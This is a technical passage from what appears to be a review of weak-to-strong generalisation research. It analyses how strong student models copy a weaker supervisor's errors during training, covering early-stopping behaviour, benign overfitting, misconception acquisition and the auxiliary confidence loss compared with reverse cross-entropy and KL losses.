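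The salience view predicts much less copying on inputs that the student had already answered correctly. The hard-to-fit view could also explain this result, because those inputs are probably easier on average, and a supervisor's mistakes on easy inputs may be more erratic and so harder to predict. To distinguish the two views, the experimenter would have to compare equally predictable errors, for example by training a separate model to predict where the supervisor goes wrong. If copying still depended on the student's earlier answers, the student's knowledge would matter in its own right. Otherwise, the hard-to-fit view would be the better explanation.

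*ErrOPD* (2026) reports something similar for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own outputs and learns to bring its probabilities closer to a teacher's. The researchers kept the teacher and its error the same and varied how often the student made that error before training. Qwen3 students that already made it in at least 0.11% of their outputs were making it at least half as often as the teacher within 42 training steps. A student that never made the error did not pick it up. The threshold was sharp, between 0.05% and 0.11%, though it differed for another model.

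A student's earlier behaviour can thus determine whether an error spreads, but this is probably more common in on-policy distillation than in weak-to-strong training. In on-policy distillation, the student learns only from its own outputs, so there is almost nothing to reinforce if it never makes the error. In weak-to-strong training, the data includes the wrong label even if the student would never have chosen it.

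Even on-policy distillation did not fully protect the student from copying its teacher's errors. In one experiment, the teacher sometimes ended a list too early, while the student often ran past the end but never stopped early. Training stopped the student from running past the end but also taught it to stop too early. A teacher without the error corrected the same fault without passing on another. The student had learned the teacher's mistake along with a related correction, and a weak supervisor's labels also contain both mistakes and corrections.

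## How copying grows during training, and when to stop

The share of its supervisor's errors that a student copies can change a lot during training. The student often becomes more accurate at first, then loses part of that gain as it learns the supervisor's mistakes.

This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. When the supervisor labels sarcastic film reviews by their literal wording, a student that memorises one of the wrong labels repeats the mistake only for that review, while a student that learns the pattern also mislabels sarcastic reviews it has never seen. Memorising usually takes several passes through the same data, but a student can learn the pattern without repeated passes because each new sarcastic review in the training set is further evidence for it. This is why, as Burns and colleagues noted, the decline can begin within the first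 epoch.

### Accuracy during training

The clearest training curves from Burns and colleagues are for reward modelling, where each student trained for a single epoch. When supervisor and student were close in size, the student's accuracy on true labels typically rose throughout training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first, then started to fall well before the end of the epoch. These students were still seeing each comparison for the first time, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the decline. The same kind of decline appeared on language tasks.

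One reason for the difference between small and large gaps follows from the accuracy formula. As before, *w* is the supervisor's accuracy, *c* is the student's agreement with correct labels and *e* is the error-copying rate. During training:

change in accuracy = *w* × change in *c* − (1 − *w*) × change in *e*

If *e* rises by 0.2 and *c* stays the same, a student loses 2 points of accuracy with a supervisor that is right 90% of the time, and 8 points with one that is right 60% of the time. A student that is much more accurate than its supervisor also has more accuracy to lose.

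The decline is compatible with the finding that larger students end up copying fewer errors. A large student can reach a high peak, lose several points and still repeat fewer errors than a small student that never overrode many.

How soon the decline starts also depends on which labels are wrong. In the experiment with equally accurate label sets, students with a real supervisor often generalised well for a while before they learned its errors. The decline came much sooner when the labels on the longest prompts were flipped, while students trained on randomly flipped labels often kept improving throughout training. The safe number of training steps may therefore differ greatly between supervisors.

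### What better stopping could gain

To measure the cost of training too long, the researchers looked up the step at which each student scored best on true labels and compared it with other stopping points:

| Task | Best step compared with | Gain in PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | End of training | About 5 points |
| Language tasks | End of training | 15 points |
| Language tasks | Best step according to weak labels | 10 points |
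| Language tasks, large gaps only | Best step according to weak labels | 15 points |

On the language tasks, using weak labels to choose when to stop training recovered only about 5 of the 15 points. The main language results already include this gain because Burns and colleagues stopped training this way. They did not use early stopping in their main chess and reward-modelling runs.

These gains are probably slight overestimates, as the researchers note, because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one. On a test set of 1,000 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The best of ten equally good models with independent errors would score about 2 points too high on average. If the ceiling were 20 points above the supervisor, that error would add 10 points to PGR. The real bias should be smaller, because models from neighbouring steps of one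 training run answer most questions the same way. Noise can't explain why accuracy keeps falling when the gap is large.

Using true labels to decide when to stop training shows how much accuracy a student loses, but this method is not usable in the situation these experiments simulate, because people there cannot reliably tell which labels are true.

If some true labels are available, even a few can help decide when to stop training. In the first section's example, the supervisor is right 70% of the time and *e* rises from 0.3 to 0.6. If the student only adds errors and corrects none, its earlier and later versions differ on 9% of inputs, and the earlier one is right on all of them. A random sample of 100 inputs would contain about nine such cases, enough to show which version is better. If accuracy fell by only one point, it would take about 1,000 labels to find ten such cases. But the labels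 have to be right on the inputs that the supervisor gets wrong, and for a superhuman student these may be inputs that nobody can judge.

### Why weak-label validation stops too late

The obvious substitute is to hold out some weakly labelled data and stop when the student's agreement with it is highest. The table extends the same example into an invented training run, with a ceiling of 0.90:

| Stage | *c* | *e* | Accuracy | Agreement | PGR |
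|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still learning the task | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.770 | 0.650 | 0.35 |
| Most accurate | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.875 | 0.755 | 0.875 |
| Copying more errors | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.830 | 0.800 | 0.65 |
| End of training | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.845 | 0.425 |

From the second row to the last, accuracy falls while agreement rises, because each newly copied error is wrong under the true labels but matches the weak ones. Validating on weak labels would therefore lead us to choose the last row, where PGR is less than half its peak.

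Agreement with held-out weak labels still helps detect memorisation, because a student that memorises training examples at the expense of general patterns also gets worse at predicting those labels. This may be why using weak labels to decide when to stop training gained a few points on the language tasks, where students saw each example twice.

Research on label noise can give a more favourable impression of this method. Toner (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, found that in many typical settings, accuracy on held-out data with noisy labels is enough to choose a near-optimal stopping point, provided that the noise resembles the noise in the training set. It is easy to see why this works when the errors are random. If a random 30% of labels in a two-class task are wrong, then on new inputs:

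agreement = 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × (1 − accuracy) = 0.3 + 0.4 × accuracy

Agreement and accuracy now rise and fall together, so they peak at the same step. The formula fails once the student can predict which inputs have wrong labels, as it often can with a real weak supervisor.

### Why students learn the truth first

Early stopping can help only if the student learns the task before it learns the errors, which is the usual order when the errors are random. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), neural networks can fit even completely random labels, but only after many training steps. Until then, random errors on similar inputs largely cancel out.

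A weak supervisor's errors don't cancel out, because they follow their own patterns. The student learns the truth first only if those patterns are slower to learn. Medvedev and colleagues studied such a case in 2025 with random-feature networks, in which the first layer keeps its random initial values and only the output weights change. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) uses the same set-up to follow the student throughout training. Its supervisor has a limited number of neurons and has learned the true function as well as it can. The student is infinitely wide and trains on unlimited data, so it has no individual examples to memorise.

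The student breaks the supervisor's function into separate patterns and learns each at its own speed. After time *t*, it has learned this share of a pattern:

1 − e^(−ψ*t*)

Simple patterns have a large ψ and complicated ones a small ψ. Suppose that the truth is a single pattern of size 1 with ψ = 1. The supervisor predicts 0.6 times this pattern, plus an unrelated pattern with a mean square of 0.24 and ψ = 0.01. Its squared error is 0.4² + 0.24 = 0.40. The student then develops as follows:

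| Training time | Squared error against the truth | Squared distance from the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.284 |
| 5 | 0.164 | 0.217 |
| 100 | 0.256 | 0.032 |
| Unlimited | 0.400 | 0 |

By time 5, the student has learned nearly all of the first pattern and hardly any of the second. After that, it mostly learns the supervisor's error. The values in the last column keep falling throughout, so validation on the supervisor's predictions would never give a reason to stop training.

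Even a student stopped at the best time keeps an error of about 0.16, because it also copies the supervisor's underestimate of the true pattern. That error is the square of the supervisor's error, and Oliveira and Paquette prove that no stopping time can lower it further in their model when the truth has size 1. The underestimate would matter less in classification, since 0.6 times the truth still has the right sign.

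The useful period can be long in high dimensions. In one of their cases, the inputs have *d* dimensions, the supervisor has *d*³ neurons and the truth is a pattern of degree 2. Patterns of higher degree are more complicated, and learning one of degree *k* takes time proportional to *d*^(*k*+1). With *d* = 100, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the student needs a million units of time to learn the truth and ten billion to learn patterns of degree 4, which is when it copies the supervisor's errors. The supervisor's error is around 1%, and a student that stops in time can reach about 0.01%.

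Early stopping works less well when the truth has several parts. Oliveira and Paquette describe a truth with a large, simple part and a very small, complicated part, both of which the supervisor can learn. By the time the student has learned the small part, it has also copied some of the supervisor's errors about the large part, so no single stopping time suits both. If the supervisor cannot represent the complicated part at all, the student improves on it by at most a constant factor, no matter when training stops.

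Their theorems apply to an approximation that averages out the networks' randomness. The researchers assume real random-feature networks behave the same way, and their simulations closely match the approximation.

### How a student forgets what it has learned

Finetuned language models don't have fixed random features, so it matters whether the same sequence occurs in networks that learn their features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* studies this with small convolutional networks. Each input contains noise and two signals that indicate its class. The signals can be both easy, both hard, or one of each. The student can learn both kinds. The supervisor can use only the easy ones, so it guesses on inputs with two hard signals and mislabels half of them.

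The paper proves that, with abundant data, a student that stops training at the right time gives the true answer for every training example, including mislabeled ones. It also gets nearly all new inputs right. The student learns the hard signal from inputs that also have an easy one, through the overlap mechanism that Shin and colleagues described.

The paper suggests, but does not prove, that accuracy falls later because of how the training loss weights examples. Each example changes the student in proportion to the probability the student gives to the class that the label rules out. Examples the student already fits therefore have little influence, while wrong labels it confidently rejects have a lot.

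The paper's simulation had 30% of inputs with both signals and 30% with only hard signals. Half of the latter, or 15% of all inputs, had wrong labels. At the start, a student that gives every answer a probability of 0.5 is pushed by these amounts:

- Towards the hard signal: 0.5 × (0.30 + 0.15) = 0.225
- Away from it: 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075

Now suppose the student has learned to give the true answer a probability of 0.73 on inputs with only hard signals and 0.993 on inputs with both. The balance becomes:

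- Towards the hard signal: 0.27 × 0.15 + 0.007 × 0.30 ≈ 0.04
- Away from it: 0.73 × 0.15 ≈ 0.11

The student learned the hard signal from inputs that now barely influence it, and the wrong labels now outweigh the right ones. Further training can therefore make the student forget something it had learned correctly.

In the simulation, the supervisor was 85.1% accurate. A student trained on 20,000 examples labelled by the supervisor became nearly perfect on new inputs while it still agreed with about 85% of its training labels. With further training, it agreed with more of those labels, and its accuracy on new inputs fell. In such runs, accuracy often ended near or below the supervisor's.

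### When fitting every label does no harm

A student can fit every weak label and still outperform its supervisor if it memorises the supervisor's errors individually instead of learning a rule that predicts them. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives an example with the same numbers as the random-feature table. The supervisor's only useful feature mixes the truth with noise, and its squared error is about 0.40. The student has one feature that matches the truth exactly and many irrelevant random ones. When it trains on the weak labels, it uses the irrelevant features to reproduce the supervisor's noise on each training example. On new inputs, those features take new random values and contribute almost nothing. The student's error there is therefore only about 0.16, the same as early stopping achieved in the earlier example,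 even though it fits its training labels almost perfectly.

The two cases differ because the infinitely wide student could learn the supervisor's error as a general pattern. It had a feature that predicts the error on new inputs, and unlimited data to learn the pattern from. The student here has no such feature.

David Wu and Anant Sahai prove a related result for classification in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024). In their linear model, the supervisor and student both fit all their training labels exactly, using the smallest possible weights. Without early stopping, the student either guesses at random or becomes almost perfect, depending on the conditions.

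The amount of data can decide which kind of overfitting occurs. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, a student with only 75 weakly labelled examples memorised them all and did about as well as its supervisor. With 2,000 examples, it again fit every label but became clearly more accurate than the supervisor. The paper's theory predicts this change from the quantity:

*np*²*s*⁴ / (σ⁴*d*)

Here *n* is the number of examples, *p* the share with both signals, *s* the strength of the hard signal, σ the noise level and *d* the dimension. Overfitting is harmful when the quantity is below one constant and benign when it is above another. The quantity was about 0.5 with 75 examples and 13.5 with 2,000. With 20,000 examples, the student was in the data-abundant regime, where long training led to a decline.

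The researchers saw a similar pattern on pairs of handwritten digits, some of which they had made very faint. They trained every student for 300 epochs:

| Weakly labelled examples | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06% | 84.62% | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.93% | 88.34% | +2.41 |
| 1,500 | 86.42% | 88.46% | +2.04 |
| 2,000 | 86.69% | 87.44% | +0.75 |
| 2,500 | 85.86% | 86.55% | +0.69 |

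The gain rises and then shrinks, as the theory predicts. But the later decline could be chance, because the standard deviation of student accuracy across the five runs in each row was 1.2 to 4.0 points.

Larger networks may suffer less from fitting wrong labels, at least when those labels are unpredictable. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports that larger, deeper image networks performed best after fitting all their training labels, and that stopping earlier brought no visible improvement. Existing theory for shallow networks predicts the opposite. The result is encouraging for a supervisor's random errors, but it doesn't show that large students are safe from predictable ones. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, language models did lose accuracy when they trained on labels from much weaker supervisors.

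### How many examples teach a misconception

*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how quickly language models can pick up a systematic error. It examines algebra mistakes, with the aim of simulating pupils for use in education. A program, rather than a weak supervisor, generated the wrong solutions by applying a faulty rule, such as turning *b*(*cx* + *d*) into *bcx* + *d*.

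The researchers used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and first trained each to solve at least 90% of simple equations. They then trained separate copies on 100 to 3,200 worked solutions that all contained the same misconception. They counted a misconception as learned when the model reproduced it on 90% of the relevant problems.

The models learned many misconceptions slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the number of examples grew. Some misconceptions took far fewer examples than the 2,000 correct ones per problem type that the models had needed to learn the right method, while others took many more. The models also lost much of their ability to solve equations correctly. Their accuracy fell most on problems where the faulty rule applied, but it also fell substantially on other problems.

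If weak supervision has the same effect, a student that learns one of its supervisor's misconceptions could start making mistakes on inputs the supervisor gets right. Its *c* would fall as its *e* rose, and it could end up less accurate than its supervisor.

When Liu and colleagues mixed in as few as one correct solution for every four wrong ones, the models kept the misconception where it applied and recovered much of their accuracy on other problems. When models learned ten misconceptions at once, from 100 to 800 examples each, their share of correct solutions when asked for them rose from 93% to 98%. The researchers suggest that seeing several kinds of mistake helped the models tell right from wrong reasoning. With 80 examples per misconception, only one of the ten reached the 90% threshold.

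The models also needed training data that showed the steps of each solution. When the data contained only wrong final answers, they reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, even with 1,600 examples. Students in two-class classification learn some of their supervisors' errors from labels without steps, but they only have to predict which inputs get the wrong label, whereas the algebra models had to work out a specific wrong number. The algebra result suggests that students might copy errors more readily from supervisors that write out their reasoning.

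### Stopping rules that need no true labels

Research on label noise has produced stopping rules that need neither true labels nor a separate validation set. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) proposes stopping when the model's predictions on its training data fluctuate least. The rule assumes that predictions settle once the model has learned the main patterns and become unstable again when it starts to fit wrong labels.

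*Intersection of Parallels as an Early Stopping Criterion* (2022) compares copies of a model that start from different initial values. A measure of the distance between them follows an L-shaped curve during training, and the paper's rule is to stop training at the bend. The paper reports that this rule gives better results on new inputs than existing methods across several types of data.

It is unclear whether either rule would work with a weak supervisor. If the supervisor's errors follow a pattern, two copies of a student may both learn them, and the distance between the copies would not show this. A student might also learn the pattern so gradually, or so early, that its predictions never settle in between.

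The supervisor's accuracy might be a better guide. In the data-abundant theory of *From Linear to Nonlinear*, a student that stops at the right time matches all the correct training labels and none of the wrong ones, so its agreement with the training labels equals the supervisor's accuracy *w*. This suggests stopping when agreement reaches *w*. The supervisor's confidence may provide an estimate of *w*, since Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, meaning labels with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time.

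In the invented training run above, held-out agreement reaches 0.70 between the first two rows. If *e* is still 0.30 at that point, the student's accuracy is 0.82 and its PGR is 0.60. Stopping there is too early, but it gives a higher PGR than the 0.425 from waiting for the highest agreement. The rule appears to be untested, and it could fail badly with a student that copies errors from the start. For example, a student with *c* = 0.80 and *e* = 0.47 also has an agreement of about 0.70, but its accuracy is only 0.72.

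## What the auxiliary confidence loss does

A stopping rule can only select from the states a student passes through during naive finetuning. Burns and colleagues also tried changing the training objective. Their auxiliary confidence loss rewards the student partly for agreeing with the weak label and partly for being confident in its own current answer, even when the label contradicts that answer. On the language tasks, this worked better than the other methods they tried.

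### Two forms of the same loss

Take a two-class question with the answers "correct" and "incorrect". Let *y* be the probability that the weak label gives to "correct", and *q* the probability that the student gives it. Let *h* be the student's hardened prediction, which is 1 if *q* is above a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise. Cross-entropy measures how badly *q* fits a target:

CE(target, *q*) = −target × ln *q* − (1 − target) × ln(1 − *q*)

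The confidence loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropies:

loss = (1 − *a*) × CE(*y*, *q*) + *a* × CE(*h*, *q*)

The weight *a* sets how much the student's own answer counts, and *a* = 0 is naive finetuning. The target only ever multiplies a logarithm, so adding the two terms gives a single cross-entropy to the weighted average of the two targets:

loss = CE((1 − *a*)*y* + *ah*, *q*)

Suppose the true answer is "correct", the student gives it a probability of 0.7, and the weak label gives it only 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, *h* is 1:

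| Weight *a* | Target | Effect of this example on the student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | Pulls it towards the wrong answer |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Makes it less sure of the right answer |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | Makes it surer of the right answer |

The target is at least *a* when *h* is 1 and at most 1 − *a* when *h* is 0. So if *a* is above 0.5 and the threshold is 0.5, an example's own label cannot move the student's prediction across the threshold, however confident the label is.

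The auxiliary confidence loss protects the student's wrong answers as well as its right ones. If the student assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.3 and the weak label assigns it 0.8, the training target at *a* = 0.75 is 0.2. Training toward that target makes the student more confident in its mistake, even though the weak label is right.

The student can change its answer to an example only through other examples, which adjust the same weights. Each example pushes the student's log odds in proportion to the difference between that example's target and *q*. Suppose the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 on two similar reviews, and the weak labels give it 0.8 on one and 0.2 on the other. Under naive finetuning, the first review pushes towards the right answer with a strength of 0.1 and the second pushes away from it with a strength of 0.5. With *a* = 0.75, both push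 towards it, with strengths of 0.25 and 0.1.

The weak labels therefore still affect training, since an answer gets two and a half times as much reinforcement when it matches the weak label as when it doesn't. If the student has two conflicting rules for sorting reviews, the rule that matches the labels more often will strengthen faster, and may eventually change the student's answers on other reviews. But wrong labels that contradict the student's confident answers no longer dominate training the way they did in the account of forgetting in *From Linear to Nonlinear*.

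### The threshold and the warm-up

Burns and colleagues set the threshold at the median of the student's predictions in each batch of 32 examples, rather than keeping it at 0.5. Exactly half of the examples in each batch therefore counted as "correct". Their datasets were balanced, so about half of the true answers were "correct" too.

A fixed threshold would be risky for a student that leans towards one answer. If the threshold were 0.5 and the student gave "correct" a higher probability than that on every input, the loss would reinforce that answer every time. With the batch median as the threshold, the loss reinforces "correct" only on the half of the batch where the student gives it the highest probabilities.

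The drawback is that the protection now depends on how the student's probability for an example compares with its probabilities for the rest of the batch. If the median is 0.75, the student that gives "correct" a probability of 0.7 gets *h* = 0, and its target at *a* = 0.75 falls to 0.05, which is worse than the weak label. A random batch of 32 from a balanced dataset contains exactly 16 examples of each class only about 14% of the time, so even a student that ranked every example perfectly would get a wrong *h* on about two examples per batch, on average.

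On unbalanced data, a median threshold would do much more harm. If only 10% of the true answers were "correct", it would label 50% of the batch that way, so at least 40% of the batch would get the wrong *h*. Burns and colleagues say the threshold should in that case come from the share of each class in the weak model's predictions. They also note that the balancing is practical only for classification with few classes, which excludes tasks where the model writes free text.

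The weight *a* rises linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training, to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. With a maximum of 0.75, *a* passes 0.5 after about 13% of training. Until then, a confident weak label can still change the student's answer on its own.

The student probably needs this period of low *a*. It starts with an output layer that the researchers built from the pretrained model's weights for the characters "0" and "1", and its first answers may not address the intended question. If *a* were high from the start, the loss could reinforce whatever those answers were. By the time *a* is high, the weak labels have had some chance to identify the task, as the salience view requires.

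A maximum weight of 0.5 is just enough to stop a wrong weak label from moving the target past the midpoint. A weak label that gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 produces a target of 0.5, and any less extreme label leaves the target on the student's side. Smaller students therefore usually kept their answer on a disputed example, but with much less confidence.

### Results for the GPT-4 family

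With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, the student recovered almost the whole gap even with the smallest supervisors. Finetuning with this loss generally beat five-shot prompting with the supervisor's labels.

In the first section's example, a rise in PGR from 0.25 to 0.80 would mean that the student repeats about 35% of the supervisor's errors instead of about 72%.

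The agreement figures from Burns and colleagues support the same conclusion. The loss significantly lowered agreement between student and supervisor, mostly on inputs where the supervisor was wrong. If it had merely made students more likely to disagree with any label, they would have rejected more correct labels as well.

Students trained with the confidence loss also lost less accuracy late in training. At large gaps, stopping at the best step according to true labels instead of weak labels raised PGR by 15 points under naive finetuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss. The gain may be smaller partly because these students had less left to recover. At the very largest gap, they had about 20 points of PGR still to recover, compared with about 75 for naive students.

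Tuning on the test cases is unlikely to explain the main result, because Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets, and held out the full GPT-4 model and most of the other datasets. However, the largest students also had a higher maximum weight on the confidence loss, so some of the apparent benefit of size could come from that weight.

The loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning for smaller students, and it helped little or did harm in some cases where supervisor and student were close in size. One reason is that a student's disagreement with its supervisor is better evidence of an error when the student is much more accurate. If their mistakes are independent, and the student's own answers are right 90% of the time and the supervisor's 60%, the student is right in about 86% of their disagreements. With accuracies of 75% and 70%, it is right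 in only about 56%.

The loss also failed on some tasks where larger models do worse even when trained on true labels. On such tasks, it makes little sense to reinforce a large student's own answers. EleutherAI's summary of the 2023 results also lists chess as a failure.

### A replication with smaller models

EleutherAI compared the confidence loss, with a weight of 0.5, to ordinary cross-entropy when Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B. Because it processed one example at a time, it set the threshold at the median of the 32 most recent predictions. The confidence loss did better on 16 of the 21 datasets where the scores left room for improvement.

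The effect of the auxiliary confidence loss varied a lot in size across datasets. EleutherAI ran two one-sided tests of whether the loss helps on a typical dataset. A paired *t*-test, which compares the average difference with its variation across datasets, gave p = 0.135. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave p = 0.079. If the loss had no effect, results at least this favourable would occur by chance about 13.5% and 7.9% of the time, respectively.

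Counting wins alone gives a stronger result. If each loss were equally likely to win on any dataset, the confidence loss would win 16 or more out of 21 only about 1.3% of the time. The other two tests are less favourable because they also account for the size of the differences, which suggests that the confidence loss sometimes did worse by a large margin compared with its typical win. The count also treats the datasets as independent, although two are versions of the same science questions, with and without supporting text. Most likely, the confidence loss often helped a little and sometimes did more noticeable harm.

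EleutherAI's finding that the confidence loss made little difference is consistent with the 2023 results. EleutherAI estimated where its models would fall in the range that Burns and colleagues tested, assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of model size. On those assumptions, Llama 3 8B corresponds to a model with about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's compute, and the student had only about 256 times the compute of its supervisor. The 2023 experiments spanned a factor of ten million in compute, and the confidence loss also made little difference in the part of that range that matches EleutherAI's models.

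The replication therefore does not test the largest claim. EleutherAI also scored models by ROC AUC, which depends only on how they rank the items. If the median threshold helps a student partly by correcting a general bias towards one answer, that correction would improve accuracy but not ROC AUC.

### Why other confidence losses did less

A simpler way to encourage confidence is to penalise entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. For two classes, entropy is highest at *q* = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. Burns and colleagues tried an entropy loss and a similar one based on the squared distance of *q* from 0.5. Both seemed to help in early experiments with linear probes, but they generally did worse than the main confidence loss in finetuning. Both losses also gave negative results when the classes were highly unbalanced or the researchers left out the rebalancing.

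As EleutherAI described, the entropy loss is closely related to the main one. The entropy loss uses the student's unhardened prediction *q* in place of the hardened prediction *h*. This works only if training accounts for the target changing with the prediction. If the target were held fixed at (1 − *a*)*y* + *aq*, its distance from *q* would be (1 − *a*) times the distance between *y* and *q*, so the student would follow the weak label in smaller steps.

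The important difference is what happens near the boundary. This table shows how strongly one example pushes the student's log odds when the weak label gives the true answer 0.2. Positive numbers push towards the supervisor's wrong answer and negative numbers push away from it. Both confidence methods have a weight of 0.75, with the threshold at 0.5:

| Student's probability for the true answer | Naive finetuning | Entropy loss | Main confidence loss |
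|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The entropy loss barely holds a student at 0.70 probability on the correct answer, and it lets a student at 0.55 drift towards the error. Entropy peaks at 0.5, so its slope there is zero and the penalty gives no push where it is most needed. The squared-distance loss has the same weakness. Hardening may have done better because it makes the main loss strongest near the boundary.

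Burns and colleagues also tried a product loss, which sets each answer's target in proportion to the student's probability times the weak label's. In the running example, the products are 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the true answer and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the wrong one. Dividing by their sum gives a target of about 0.37 for the true answer, so this label does pull the student across the boundary. A student at 0.9 would get a target of about 0.69 and keep its answer for now.

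But multiplying probabilities in this way multiplies the odds. Each time the student reaches its target, a label of 0.2 divides its odds on the true answer by four, as the contradicting labels did in the Bayesian calculation. The product loss can therefore delay copying but cannot prevent it if the student keeps seeing the same kind of error. In preliminary experiments on two language tasks, it beat naive finetuning but did poorly compared with the main loss. Using the geometric mean instead of the product did not improve results further. The product loss might be easier to adapt to models that write text, because it treats each example separately and needs no threshold that depends on the batch.

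EleutherAI's confidence-window loss goes further and drops every example on which the student is confident, meaning its probability is further from 0.5 than the median weak label is. If the median weak label is 0.3 away from 0.5, a student at 0.9 skips the example, while a student at 0.7 still learns from the weak label, even if it is wrong. Neither this loss nor the entropy loss was convincingly better than cross-entropy.

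### Reversing the loss

Another group of methods keeps the weak label as the only target but measures the mismatch differently. Ordinary cross-entropy averages the student's log probabilities, weighted by the supervisor's probabilities. Reverse cross-entropy swaps their roles:

reverse CE = −*q* ln *y* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *y*)

This is a straight line in *q*, so a student that fully minimises it always gives the supervisor's preferred answer with complete confidence. With a weak label of 0.2, the best *q* is 0. Reverse KL divergence subtracts the student's entropy from this quantity, which moves the minimum back to *q* = *y*, so a student that fully minimises reverse KL reproduces the supervisor's probabilities.

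Neither minimum overrides an error, so any benefit has to come from the path training takes. For reverse cross-entropy, the push on the student's log odds includes the factor *q*(1 − *q*), which is tiny when the student is confident. With the same weak label of 0.2, the push towards the wrong answer is 0.29 for a student at 0.7, compared with 0.50 under ordinary cross-entropy. At 0.99, it is only 0.01, compared with 0.79. The push from reverse KL is almost as small there, at 0.06. These losses therefore protect answers the student is already very confident in, but protect moderate beliefs much less.

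Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, argue that reverse KL concentrates on the supervisor's confident predictions and puts less weight on its unreliable low probabilities. They also prove a version of the misfit theorem for classification. Under the same assumptions of convexity and that the student can represent the true function, a student that minimises reverse KL beats its supervisor by at least the reverse KL divergence between them. Again, the theorem guarantees no gain if the student can reproduce the supervisor exactly.

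In their main experiments, GPT-2 models supervised larger GPT-2 models on two chat datasets, one about harmless replies and the other about helpful ones. Reverse KL beat ordinary KL in all 12 combinations of models and data, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. With Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on the harmlessness data, the accuracies were:

| Supervisor → student | Cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy | KL | Reverse KL |
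|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B → 7B | 95.00% | 95.36% | 95.07% | 95.28% |
| 3B → 14B | 95.90% | 96.10% | 95.70% | 95.80% |
| 7B → 14B | 96.12% | 96.82% | 96.44% | 96.51% |

Ordinary cross-entropy and ordinary KL differ only by the entropy of the weak labels, which the student cannot change, so they are the same training objective. Differences between their two columns therefore roughly measure noise. These differences reach 0.32 points, more than any gain from reverse KL in this table. Reverse cross-entropy gains 0.20 to 0.70 points, so only some of its gains are larger than the noise.

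Yao and colleagues also randomly swapped some of the weak labels. When GPT-2 Medium learned from GPT-2 with 30% of its labels swapped, the student reached 81.6% with ordinary cross-entropy and 89.5% with reverse cross-entropy. The difference is large but comes from a single run. A student also cannot predict random swaps, so the result is weak evidence about resistance to a supervisor's misconceptions. Yao and colleagues warn that reverse KL may become overconfident in wrong answers under extreme noise.

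The reverse losses can complement the confidence loss. On the harmlessness data, Yao and colleagues found that the confidence loss alone modestly improved GPT-2 students, and that replacing the ordinary cross-entropy in that loss with reverse cross-entropy improved them further.

### Losses that adapt to the supervisor's confidence

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, propose a confidence-adaptive loss that uses reverse cross-entropy for the 5% to 30% of weak labels with the lowest confidence and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. They compare it with symmetric cross-entropy, an older method for noisy labels that adds the two losses on every example.

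Reverse cross-entropy pushes the student very little on the least certain labels, even though its minimum treats a 53% guess as a certainty. If the weak label gives the true answer a probability of 0.47 and the student gives it 0.9, ordinary cross-entropy pushes the student towards the wrong answer with a strength of 0.43, and the reverse version with about 0.01. In practice, the adaptive loss may work mainly by leaving the student's confident answers mostly unchanged when the weak label is uncertain.

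Xu and colleagues tested the five losses on the same kinds of chat data, with six pairs of GPT-2 and Qwen models on each dataset. These are average accuracies over the six pairs:

| Loss | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.2% | 67.4% |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 94.9% | 68.0% |
| Confidence loss | 95.2% | 68.0% |
| Confidence-adaptive loss | 95.5% | 68.4% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 95.3% | 68.7% |

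The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy for all six pairs on helpfulness, but for only one on harmlessness. Reverse cross-entropy had similar results. On harmlessness, it did worse than ordinary cross-entropy for all three Qwen pairs. This is the opposite of the Qwen2.5 result above, so the advantage of reverse cross-entropy may depend on the models.

They also repeated the image experiment in which AlexNet supervises two DINO vision models:

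| Loss | ResNet-50 student | ViT-B/8 student |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.7% | 66.7% |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 44.7% | 54.6% |
| Confidence loss | 61.7% | 68.1% |
| Confidence-adaptive loss | 61.7% | 70.0% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 61.7% | 68.4% |

Only the stronger student benefited from any of the new losses, which fits the finding that the confidence loss helps only when the gap between supervisor and student is large. Used alone, reverse cross-entropy did very badly, and both students scored below the 56.6% that Burns and colleagues reported for AlexNet.

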